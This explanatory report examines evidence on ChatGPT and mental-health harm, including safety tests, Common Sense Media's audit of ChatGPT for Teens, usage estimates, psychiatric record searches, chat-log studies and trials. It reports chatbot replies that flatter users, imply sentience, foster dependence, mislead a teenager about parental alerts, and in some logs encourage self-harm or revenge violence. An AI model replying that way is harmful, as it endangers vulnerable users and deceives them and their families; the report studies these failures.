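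OpenAI's later scores also improved. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release* reported that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, did better than earlier versions in all three areas. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra outscored its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories of a test for users under 18. It improved most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, and less on self-harm, emotional reliance, sexual content and gore.

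OpenAI says that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable because its rules, graders and test conversations change. The difference between the 91% of October 2025 and a score from September 2026 therefore can't be taken as progress. OpenAI's latest card, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), came out on 17 November, six days before the report of the 41% failure rate.

### Why the scores differ

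| Published | Tester | What ChatGPT received | What the graders looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | RAND | 30 single questions, each 100 times | A direct answer | None at very high risk; 78% at high risk |
| August 2025 | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Messages from supposed teenagers; 1,200 replies | Harmful content | More than half harmful |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Over 1,000 difficult conversations per subject | Compliance with OpenAI's rules | 91% to 97% compliant |
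| 2026 | Peart and colleagues | Everyday chats with scattered signs of distress | The reply support workers wanted | 3% to 6% for GPT-5.5 and three other models |
| November 2026 | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Messages from simulated children | Harmful content | 41% harmful; 82% with simple workarounds |

A chatbot can score well on tests of single replies and still frequently give dangerous replies to heavy users. Suppose each reply has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, independently of the others. Someone like Adam Raine could get 300 replies within days, and the chance that at least one would be dangerous is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or 26%. If the rate is 1%, that chance rises to 95%. In practice, failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so a few users would get many dangerous replies and most would get none.

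OpenAI sets stricter limits for users it knows or suspects to be minors, for example on eating disorders and emotional reliance. The same reply may therefore break its rules if the user says they are 13 but not if they say they are 30.

Graders can disagree about the same reply even when they agree on the user's age. If ChatGPT refuses a dangerous question and says nothing else, RAND's coders would mark the reply as non-direct, the safer result for such a question. They separately noted whether a reply suggested help. The refusal would probably also pass OpenAI's 2026 measure, which checks that a reply contains nothing its rules forbid. A psychiatrist might fail it because it didn't ask whether the person was safe.

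OpenAI also replaces its models so quickly that an independent test that takes three months to run and publish will often describe a model most people no longer use. The company replaced the August 2025 version of GPT-5 within seven weeks, and by November 2026 it had moved on to GPT-6.2.

### Protections added since the first lawsuit

OpenAI has also changed how ChatGPT handles sensitive messages, using a router to send them to another model. The router originally sent them to reasoning models. By October 2025, if a user had selected GPT-5's automatic setting or a non-reasoning model, it sent them to GPT-5 Instant to get a good reply sooner. Someone chatting with GPT-4o could therefore get a newer model's answer when the danger was greatest. This fails if the router doesn't detect the danger. The new model also receives the earlier conversation, including any bad advice in it, and may continue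 in the same direction.

Parental controls work only if a parent and teenager link their accounts. The parent can then turn off ChatGPT's memory, set Quiet Hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive alerts about possible self-harm and some other dangers. Parents can't normally read the chats. Teenagers can refuse the link or end it at any time, including those who want to hide suicidal thoughts. The controls don't apply to adults such as Zane Shamblin and Joshua Enneking.

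ChatGPT's age prediction is meant to protect teenagers who give a false age. The software estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the topics they discuss, when they use ChatGPT and how old the account is. In October 2025 OpenAI said it would apply the under-18 settings whenever it wasn't confident of a user's age. But *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a prediction can take up to two weeks. Until then, the user gets weaker protections than a known teenager. An adult mistaken for a minor can leave the teenage settings by verifying their age through an outside service.

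ChatGPT for Teens combines these measures. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (18 August 2026), OpenAI promised to place users in it automatically if they gave an age between 13 and 17 or if the company's software estimated that they were under 18. The teen version adds instructions, classifiers and interface features to ordinary ChatGPT and is not a separate model. It restricts sensitive content, suggests breaks and steers homework questions towards a tutoring feature called Study mode. OpenAI also said ChatGPT should not encourage teenagers to depend on it emotionally or imply that it has feelings.

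On launch day, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how many families had linked their accounts, how quickly alerts arrived, how often the system missed a crisis, and how OpenAI would detect teenagers who weren't logged in. Both worked on the launch-day response from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families and had decided to test the product itself.

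### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published on 7 October 2026, compares the product before and after its launch. Testers ran about 2,000 prompts on teenage accounts between 13 July and 17 August, then about 2,000 more between 25 August and 28 September, repeating the earlier prompts and adding new accounts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource.

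ChatGPT generally refused to give instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and it refused sexual and romantic roleplay. Clinicians considered much of its advice sound. These results were better than those the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported a few weeks later, probably because the two groups used different prompts and standards. Common Sense Media still rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18. In *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, Bonifacic (2026) counted five key areas of failure. The report's summary covers alerts, crisis referrals, friend-like talk, Study mode and age prediction.

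**Parental alerts.** Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and posed as four troubled teenagers for between a few minutes and an hour. Every conversation contained explicit disclosures, but no parent received an alert. Accounts with weeks of crisis conversations were slightly more likely to trigger alerts. Before the launch, 541 prompts that called for a crisis resource produced two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first disclosure. After the launch, 251 such prompts produced two alerts, both within an hour of testing on those topics. Neither of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation.

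**Crisis referrals.** ChatGPT named a hotline, professional or other medical resource in 74% of its replies to the 201 prompts after the launch, down from 77% before. If testers ran each prompt once, the difference is about six replies and could easily be chance. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, which is less likely to be chance. That share fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, and from 63% to 3% for depression.

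Advice to tell a trusted adult didn't count as a referral, so the finding that ChatGPT missed 26% of referrals sounds worse than it was. ChatGPT gave that advice in 94% of replies, up from 87%, which means it still told the teenager to talk to an adult in at least three-quarters of the replies that lacked a referral. Of the changes measured, this increase bears most directly on the case of Adam Raine, whom ChatGPT had advised against opening up to his mother. However, a teenager whose parents are the problem may need the hotline more.

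The share of ChatGPT's replies to these prompts that contained a question also fell, from nearly 100% before the launch to 13% afterwards. Many of the earlier questions had been safety checks, such as whether the user felt faint. Without them, ChatGPT had less chance of detecting an emergency.

**Talking like a friend.** Testers ran 168 prompts about everyday teenage life on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. The replies before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens were mostly equivalent, and some were almost identical. In both rounds, when a tester said their friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Under OpenAI's new rules, ChatGPT was not supposed to encourage dependence. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Harrison Dupré (2026) that the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" (*OpenAI's "ChatGPT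 for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

Two other replies resemble problems described in the complaints. ChatGPT told a tester that it wouldn't contact parents, although parental notifications were switched on. That may have been literally true of the chatbot, but a teenager would take it to mean that no parent would find out. Joshua Enneking allegedly got a similarly misleading account of when OpenAI would call the police. Another tester described symptoms of psychosis, then claimed to be joking. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from its memory, which could leave it without an important warning in the next conversation.

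Parents could schedule Study Hours, but a teenager could leave Study mode by deleting one word from the message box, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment. This weakness has little to do with the deaths and injuries in the private lawsuits.

**Age prediction.** Testers registered several accounts with an age of 19 and posed as young teenagers in more than 160 chats over seven days. ChatGPT acknowledged in some replies that the user was 13, but none of the accounts was switched to the teenage version.

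The promised break reminders also rarely appeared. Testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread across several chats. A teenager who starts a new chat for each subject could therefore use ChatGPT for hours without seeing a reminder.

### OpenAI's reply to the test

OpenAI disputed the results on alerts, saying that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete", according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Common Sense Media checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stood by its interpretation.

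The objection weakens the result for some of the new accounts but doesn't explain why those linked for longer produced no alerts. Common Sense Media's explanation, that alerts depend on a history of worrying messages, is also unproven. The accounts that produced alerts had both a long history and a long-standing link, so either could be the reason. Testers could find out which by linking new accounts, waiting a day and then making one explicit disclosure on each. The three-hour delay is itself a weakness, since a worried parent might set up the link on the evening it is needed. OpenAI mentioned the delay on its help page only after reviewing the report.

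OpenAI's answer on age prediction is stronger, because a seven-day test can't show that a process taking up to two weeks doesn't work. But OpenAI also confirms that a user can say outright that they are 13 and remain on an adult account for days. The company says it deliberately relies on several signals, which protects adults from being misclassified over a joke or a piece of fiction. It could still apply the full teenage protections while it checks, as its October 2025 statement suggested it would.

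OpenAI also said its larger-scale data showed that users under 18 were shown more hotline information during the period. That could be true even if the share of suitable replies fell, for example if more teenagers discussed suicide or if the app displayed hotlines separately from the model's replies. To put the increase in context, OpenAI would need to publish the number of relevant conversations as well as the number of hotlines shown. The company said it intentionally lets users leave Study mode.

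The comparison has another weakness, which Common Sense Media acknowledges. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, so the teenage settings may not have caused every difference. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during the second round and updated GPT-6 Sol and Luna on the day the results came out.

Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it reviews, according to ABC News. That could give it a reason to be lenient, which makes a harsh rating somewhat more credible. Its published method matters more than its funding, because OpenAI could repeat the prompts on accounts linked for several days and release the results.

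### Applying the results to an earlier death

Adam Raine died 16 months before ChatGPT for Teens existed, and Mathias Habib died four months before it did. The failures of ChatGPT for Teens in September 2026 therefore don't show what ChatGPT told either of them. GPT-6 Astra's better scores also don't show that GPT-4o was safe. The tests published in August 2025 are closer to the early deaths. The clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o is even more useful, though plaintiffs would need to know which of the many versions of GPT-4o OpenAI used.

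That comparison helps show that a safer product was possible. OpenAI greatly improved its scores within seven weeks in 2025, and a plaintiff could ask why it hadn't started sooner. OpenAI could answer that a newer model made the improvement possible. California generally doesn't let plaintiffs use later safety improvements to prove negligence, but its courts allow such evidence in strict liability claims over defective products.

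Published tests can also help establish when OpenAI learned of a problem. None of those described here came out before Adam's death. By the time Mathias died in April 2026, the company had received several warnings. One was the finding by Common Sense Media (2025) that ChatGPT and its main rivals handled explicit talk of suicide better than before but consistently missed other mental health conditions. His family would still have to connect such a warning to his chats, where they describe the problem as persuasion more than a failure to notice symptoms.

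An account's settings on the day of a particular death would be more informative about that death than any average. They would show which model replied, whether the software had identified the user as a minor, whether a parent had linked an account and whether an alert went out. If Mathias's account lacked teenage protections because OpenAI had misjudged his age, age prediction failed. If the protections were on and ChatGPT still persuaded him that life was suffering, his family could argue that the protections were defective.

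## Usage data, patient records and trials on how common the harm is and what causes it

Tests with invented users can show how ChatGPT fails, but not how many real people are harmed or whether they would have been harmed anyway. OpenAI has estimated how many users show signs of a crisis, and doctors have searched patient records for cases that seem to involve chatbots. Randomised trials are the best way to identify causes, but they have mostly excluded the people most at risk.

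### How many users show signs of a crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated the shares of weekly users whose conversations showed signs of suicidal planning, of psychosis or mania, and of heavy emotional reliance on ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). The table converts these shares into numbers of people, and does the same for the 1.2 billion users reported more recently, assuming the shares haven't changed.

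| Sign | Share of weekly users | At 800 million users | At 1.2 billion users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0.05% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 | 0.01% |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0.03% |

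Some users show more than one of these signs, so adding the rows would count them more than once. Unlike the suicide figure for users, the one for messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

OpenAI called these percentages an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially as its methods improved. It has probably not released newer ones, because papers published in October and November 2026 still cite these.

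To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem, had outside clinicians review them, and used a detection system to look for those signs in real conversations. It chose to accept some false positives to miss fewer people. Because these problems are rare among users, even a low false positive rate could inflate the estimates. If the system wrongly flagged one in 1,000 users who had no suicidal plans, those mistakes would make up two-thirds of the 0.15%. OpenAI gave no error rate alongside the estimates. The system must also miss people who use euphemisms or say nothing, so the true share could be higher or lower.

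A weekly share also gives little indication of how many people are affected over a year. With 1.2 million people writing about suicidal plans each week, the yearly total could range from 1.2 million, if they were always the same people, to about 62 million, if they were different people every week.

These figures describe the state users were in when they wrote to ChatGPT. None of them measures whether ChatGPT harmed those users, since a person who writes about a suicide plan may get a reply that helps.

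### Why counting deaths can't settle the question

Suicide kills more than 720,000 people a year worldwide, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*. With a world population of about 8.1 billion, the expected number of deaths among ChatGPT's users follows from two steps:

- World rate: 720,000 ÷ 8.1 billion ≈ 9 per 100,000 people a year
- Expected deaths among 1.2 billion users: 1.2 billion × 9 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 108,000 a year, or about 2,100 a week

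That is roughly how many users would die by suicide each year if ChatGPT had no effect. The real number depends on the users' ages and countries but would still be very large. Many of these people would have used ChatGPT in their last days, and some would have told it how they felt.

The best-known suicide complaints concern eight people. Lawyers could find eight such cases among more than 100,000 deaths a year even if ChatGPT never made anyone worse. The small number of complaints doesn't show that the harm is rare either, since many families never find the chats or never sue.

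The total number of deaths would be hard to interpret even if somebody could count it. The effects in this table are invented:

| Assumed effect of ChatGPT | Deaths it causes | Deaths it prevents | Total suicides among users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 108,000 |
| Causes 1% more | 1,080 | 0 | 109,080 |
| Causes 1% more and prevents 2% | 1,080 | 2,160 | 106,920 |

In the last row, ChatGPT prevents more deaths than it causes, but it still causes 1,080 a year. Every family that has sued could therefore be right about its own case even if ChatGPT lowered the suicide rate. The overall effect matters to a regulator deciding whether teenagers should have access to chatbots, but it can't establish whether ChatGPT caused a particular death.

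A change of 1% would also be hidden by other influences on suicide rates. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US rate rose by 37% between 2000 and 2018. That is an average of about 1.8% a year, before ChatGPT existed.

By the same arithmetic, OpenAI can't tell from a flag alone which users will die by suicide. Even if every user who died by suicide in a given week had written about a plan that week, only about one in 870 of the users writing about such plans would have died. OpenAI still has good reason to offer help to everyone it flags.

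To measure ChatGPT's effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who differ in whether they use it, how much they use it or which version they get. Nearly all the published evidence either lacks such a comparison or compares people who already differed in other ways.

### Case reports of psychosis

Doctors have published accounts of individual patients who developed psychosis during heavy chatbot use. One of the most detailed, *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026), describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. It had falsely told her that a romantic interest returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives and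 ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

The chatbot probably shaped her delusions, since they closely resemble its replies. It is less clear that the chatbot made her psychotic. She had a fever and a fast heartbeat, so her doctors investigated physical causes, and several days without sleep can produce psychotic symptoms in a healthy person.

In other cases the illness had another source. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man in his thirties whose doctors thought the chatbot was one of several factors that affected his behaviour, his engagement with treatment and his decline, but not the primary cause of his illness. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages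 when he was diagnosed. He began spending most evenings with a chatbot after six weeks of medication had helped only a little. The chatbot can't have started his illness, though it may have made it harder to treat.

Case reports help identify what can happen, but they can't show how often it happens because doctors tend to write up striking patients. News coverage has the same problem, and it also repeats cases. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press reports, found 71 articles about 36 cases, so someone who has read dozens of such stories may have read about the same few people several times.

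A forensic psychiatrist in California evaluated about 30 people in a year over violent felony charges and said that chatbot use had intensified the delusions of two of them before the crime, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*. With so few people, the true share among similar defendants could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 22%. Her count also can't be used to estimate how many people with intensified delusions never hurt anyone.

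### Searches of psychiatric records

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a professor at Aarhus University in Denmark, suggested in 2023 that chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. His group later searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for such cases. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, the records ran from September 2022 to June 2025 and held more than ten million notes. The researchers searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings, then read the 181 relevant notes they found, which were about 126 patients.

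Researchers judged that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 patients, most often by worsening delusions. Aarhus University's *New research* also mentions suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. It says other patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

The 38 patients are 0.07% of everyone whose records the group searched, but 30% of those whose notes mentioned a chatbot. Neither percentage measures the risk of using a chatbot. The first is a share of all patients, including many who never used a chatbot or never told their doctor about it. The second is probably too high, because staff have more reason to record chatbot use that seems harmful than ordinary use. Østergaard calls the cases the tip of the iceberg. He also attributes part of their increase over time to greater awareness among staff, and says the study doesn't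 prove that chatbots caused the harm.

An American search of records produced a lower figure. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, examined notes on 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They kept only patients with a psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, which left 73 people after they had discarded incidental matches:

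- 28 had used a chatbot in a way that worsened their psychosis, which the researchers call AI psychosis.
- 28 had a delusion about AI but no documented chatbot use.
- 17 had used a chatbot for something harmless, such as finding recipes.

The 28 patients in the first group are 0.013% of the total. The Danish share is about five times as high, partly because the Danish researchers also counted harms other than psychosis. Bergson and colleagues say their 0.013% converges with OpenAI's estimates, including one that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. The resemblance is a coincidence, because one figure is a share of patients over more than three years and the other is a share of messages in ordinary use.

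In 18 of the 28 cases, the researchers judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas. In six, it had become the subject of the delusion. It seemed to have brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Allan Brooks's lawyers describe a case of this rare kind. Michael Lines's lawyers say GPT-4o deepened a manic episode that had already begun, which is much closer to what the doctors usually saw.

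Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of the 17 who had used chatbots harmlessly. Bergson and colleagues infer that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. This is plausible because someone with no diagnosis has no doctor to contradict the chatbot. The difference could also come from how histories are taken, since staff take a fuller history from a new patient and may ask about chatbots only when looking for an explanation.

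Staff documented 24 of the 28 cases (86%) after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, though that period covers only 57% of the months in the study. The excess fits the claim that GPT-4o was unusually sycophantic, but it could also reflect the fast growth of ChatGPT's audience and the fact that doctors had begun to hear about the problem by 2025. Staff recorded ChatGPT as the product in only 15 of the 28 cases.

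### Chat logs from people who reported harm

Patient notes seldom record what the chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses the complete logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and most of the chats were with GPT-4o, though the researchers couldn't identify the model for nine participants.

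The team listed 28 features, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to have feelings, and had a language model check every message for them. Sycophancy appeared in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, and the chatbots implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages.

The researchers themselves read every message that the model had marked as suicidal or violent. This led to two findings.

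The first is that some of the detected messages were false alarms. People confirmed 69 of the 81 messages marked as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 marked as violent. The share of false alarms would be much larger among ordinary users, who send far fewer suicidal or violent messages.

After a suicidal message, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%, or about seven messages. After a violent message, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in a third. One sentence of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, probably by confusing it with the rate for discouragement. One user threatened to kill the staff of an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her, then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted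 to.

Eighty-two messages from a handful of people are too few to establish that chatbots respond worse to threats against others than to suicidal messages. If they do, that matters for the lawsuits over killings, where plaintiffs have seen few of the chats.

Conversations also lasted more than twice as long, on average, after a message expressing romantic interest. Plaintiffs may cite this as evidence that affectionate replies keep people talking. It could equally mean that people already inclined to have a long conversation are more likely to express romantic interest.

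Data from the 19 participants can't be used to estimate how common any of this is, because many of them came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers left out logs that contained no sign of delusion. They also had no logs from contented users for comparison. The sycophancy found in 70% of messages includes repeating back what the user has said, which a chatbot may do nearly as often when it helps someone write a cover letter.

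### What users say about help and harm

People who feel that a chatbot helped them don't appear in lawsuits or, usually, in hospital records. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. Of these, 74.8% said it was often or very often helpful, and 3.0% said it was often or very often harmful. Of the 107 who said that staying safe from urges to harm or kill themselves was a very important goal, 65 said AI helped them achieve it often or almost every time.

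This is the most direct evidence that chatbots may prevent some suicides, and it deserves weight because people who had an urge are best placed to know why they didn't act on it. But the survey couldn't include anyone who had died. It also recruited people who had used AI for support, so it probably left out some who tried it once and found it useless.

A user can also be mistaken about being helped. Brooks would presumably have rated ChatGPT highly midway through his three weeks, and experiments on sycophantic replies have found that people trust a chatbot more when it takes their side. In the survey, 54.0% said an AI had made a harmful behaviour seem normal, discouraged them from talking to others, or reinforced an unfounded belief. Yet only 3.0% called their interactions often harmful. Some may have had one bad reply among hundreds of good ones, and others may not have connected a bad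 reply with how they felt later.

Varadarajan and colleagues found that people who had thought about suicide in the past year reported about the same benefits from AI as everyone else, but more harmful replies and more reliance on it. The share who had encountered at least one of the three harmful behaviours was 44.1% among people with no active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% among those with such thoughts, and 90.5% among the 21 people who had spent time in a psychiatric ward that year. People who used AI more often were no more likely to have encountered one.

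That last result is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that more use means more harm. A chatbot that tends to agree will do little damage to someone who wants help with a difficult email, but may do a lot to someone who asks whether their family would be better off without them. The sickest users may therefore get the worst replies without using the chatbot more than others. They may also interpret the same reply more negatively.

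The survey also helps explain why suicidal people talk to chatbots. Most participants (71.3%) were already in therapy or on medication, and their most common reason for turning to AI was that they didn't want to burden anyone. AI was the only support that 16.3% used, and 70% of that group had thought about suicide in the past year. If OpenAI made ChatGPT refuse to discuss suicide, some of these people would have nobody they were willing to tell.

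Referrals to professionals may also help less than developers hope. Nearly everyone had seen AI suggest professional or crisis support and approved of it, but those who saw such suggestions more often were no more likely to contact a professional. Suggestions to talk to a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. This is a correlation, and people with friends may get that suggestion more often. Still, the finding is a reason to value the advice to tell a trusted adult, which Common Sense Media didn't count as a referral when it tested ChatGPT for Teens.

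Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, according to *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who used AI as a companion must have had one too. The survey doesn't show whether AI companions make people lonely or lonely people turn to AI companions.

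### Trials of chatbot use

A randomised trial can separate these possibilities because it assigns people to conditions by chance. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI ran the largest one on ChatGPT, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they liked.

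On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end but also spent less time with other people. Because every participant used ChatGPT, the researchers couldn't tell whether it or something else, such as the holidays, caused these changes.

People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. News reports and plaintiffs find this result the most useful, but participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, even if talking to it did no harm.

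The random assignment does support conclusions about the effects of topics and voices. People assigned personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but less dependent on the chatbot. The lower dependence doesn't fit the idea that confiding in ChatGPT simply creates dependence.

The trial also tested only very light use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Adam Raine's reported average of 3.7 hours a day was about eight times the heaviest user's. Among 981 people, fewer than 0.01 suicides would be expected in 28 days, so the trial could not have detected an effect on deaths.

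In a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automatic classifiers over more than three million real conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, while most used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways. This suggests that averages will miss the people of most concern. The conversations came from a voice feature, and the researchers deliberately included its heaviest users, so the study doesn't show what share of all users belong to that small group.

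*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026), a smaller trial, randomly assigned 147 adults to a therapy app, to ChatGPT or to a comparison group that got nothing. The ChatGPT group was asked to talk to the chatbot about whatever was bothering them, three times a week for three weeks. Their depression scores on one questionnaire fell by 0.44 standard deviations more than the comparison group's, a moderate improvement. On a second depression questionnaire, and on anxiety and well-being, the differences were small and could easily have been due to chance.

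With four measures, one is fairly likely to look good by luck. The researchers did not correct for this in the ChatGPT comparison, which they had not planned in detail beforehand. With the simplest correction, the result (P = 0.02) would have missed the stricter threshold of 0.0125. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who expect to feel better often report that they do. Still, the trial found no sign that a few short conversations with GPT-4o harm people who are basically well. It can't show whether the same is true of people in danger, because the researchers excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment.

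Research on other chatbots is similarly mixed. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* pooled trials in young people and found that chatbots reduced depression overall, but the effect of generative chatbots, the category that includes ChatGPT, was not statistically significant. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell faster among students given a purpose-built well-being app than among those without it. The app is designed for a narrower use than ChatGPT, so this result doesn't show that ChatGPT is safe.

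Whether a chatbot relieves loneliness also depends on what the person would otherwise be doing. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises experiments in which AI companions temporarily reduced loneliness, more than watching YouTube did and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another study, texting an AI every day helped less than texting a randomly chosen human peer. A chatbot may therefore help people who would otherwise be alone but harm those who use it instead of calling a friend.

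### Whether illness or heavy use comes first

The link between heavy chatbot use and poor mental health is well established. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that problematic use goes with psychiatric symptoms. As with Adam Raine's growing use of ChatGPT, there are several possible explanations:

- ChatGPT makes some people ill, or makes an existing illness worse.
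- People who are becoming ill use ChatGPT more, because they sleep less, withdraw from others or have ideas that nobody else will discuss.
- Both happen, and each makes the other worse.
- Something else, such as a divorce, a lost job or drug use, causes both the illness and the heavy use.

Chats that come before a diagnosis of psychosis didn't necessarily cause the illness, because psychosis often develops over months before anyone diagnoses it. A person may start writing to ChatGPT all night because of an illness that nobody has noticed.

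Coincidence also explains some cases. The University of Michigan Depression Center's *AI and psychosis* reports that as many as 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 use AI for mental health advice, and that these are the peak years for psychosis to begin. If chatbots had no effect and future patients used them as much as their peers did, about one in five people who first became psychotic at that age would still have used AI for mental health advice.

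The records best fit the explanation that illness and chatbot use reinforce each other. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to invent facts. This would explain why Bergson and colleagues found far more cases of a chatbot worsening a patient's symptoms than of one making a healthy person ill. It would also explain why a few of ChatGPT's more than a billion users deteriorate badly while most come to no harm. But the proposal is provisional, and doctors reading old notes can't reliably tell whether a chatbot worsened a delusion or the patient was already getting worse while using one.

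### Studies that could separate the explanations

OpenAI is in the best position to test whether ChatGPT's replies contribute to the harm. When it develops a safeguard or a less sycophantic model, it could give the new version to a randomly chosen half of users first and to the rest a few weeks later. Nobody would get a worse product than they already had, and random selection would give both halves about the same mix of ill, lonely and recently divorced people. If fewer people in the first half became suicidal or delusional during those weeks, that would be strong evidence that ChatGPT's replies were part of the cause.

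Deaths are so rare that such a trial would have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each half of the trial would need roughly 16 ÷ (p × d²) people, where p is the yearly risk of suicide and d is the size of the difference. The risk in the second row is an assumption.

| Participants | Yearly risk of suicide | To detect a 10% difference | To detect a 50% difference |
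|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 9 per 100,000 | 18 million in each half | 700,000 in each half |
| Users who have written about suicidal plans | 500 per 100,000 | 320,000 in each half | 13,000 in each half |

No university could recruit that many suicidal people, but OpenAI estimates that more than a million use ChatGPT every week. The company would need their consent and a way to learn what happened to them, such as health records, because its own data could be misleading. If a new safeguard made people feel judged, they might stop mentioning suicide to ChatGPT. Fewer conversations would be flagged and the safeguard would appear to work, even if just as many people died. Emergency department visits would be a more practical outcome to measure than deaths because they are much more common.

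This trial would compare two versions of ChatGPT, so it couldn't show whether people are better off with ChatGPT than without it. It also couldn't show whether illness drives people to use chatbots more. To find that out, researchers would have to follow people from before they became seriously ill. Clinics that treat early psychosis could ask patients and people at high risk to share their chat logs and record their sleep and symptoms every week. If symptoms usually worsened before chatbot use rose, illness would be driving the use. If use rose while sleep and symptoms were still stable, the chatbot would be a more likely cause. Bergson and colleagues call for prospective studies of this kind that include chat logs. Østergaard's proposals, in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, begin with more case reports, which are quicker to collect but can't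 establish the order of events as reliably.

Hospitals could run a smaller experiment now. The doctors who treated the man with drug-induced psychosis suggest agreeing with some patients to restrict their chatbot access while they are acutely ill. Nobody knows whether this helps, so a hospital could ethically offer it to a random half of the patients who consent and give the others the usual care. If the patients with restricted access recovered sooner, continued use was probably prolonging the illness. A few hundred patients might be enough, since recovery is far more common than suicide.

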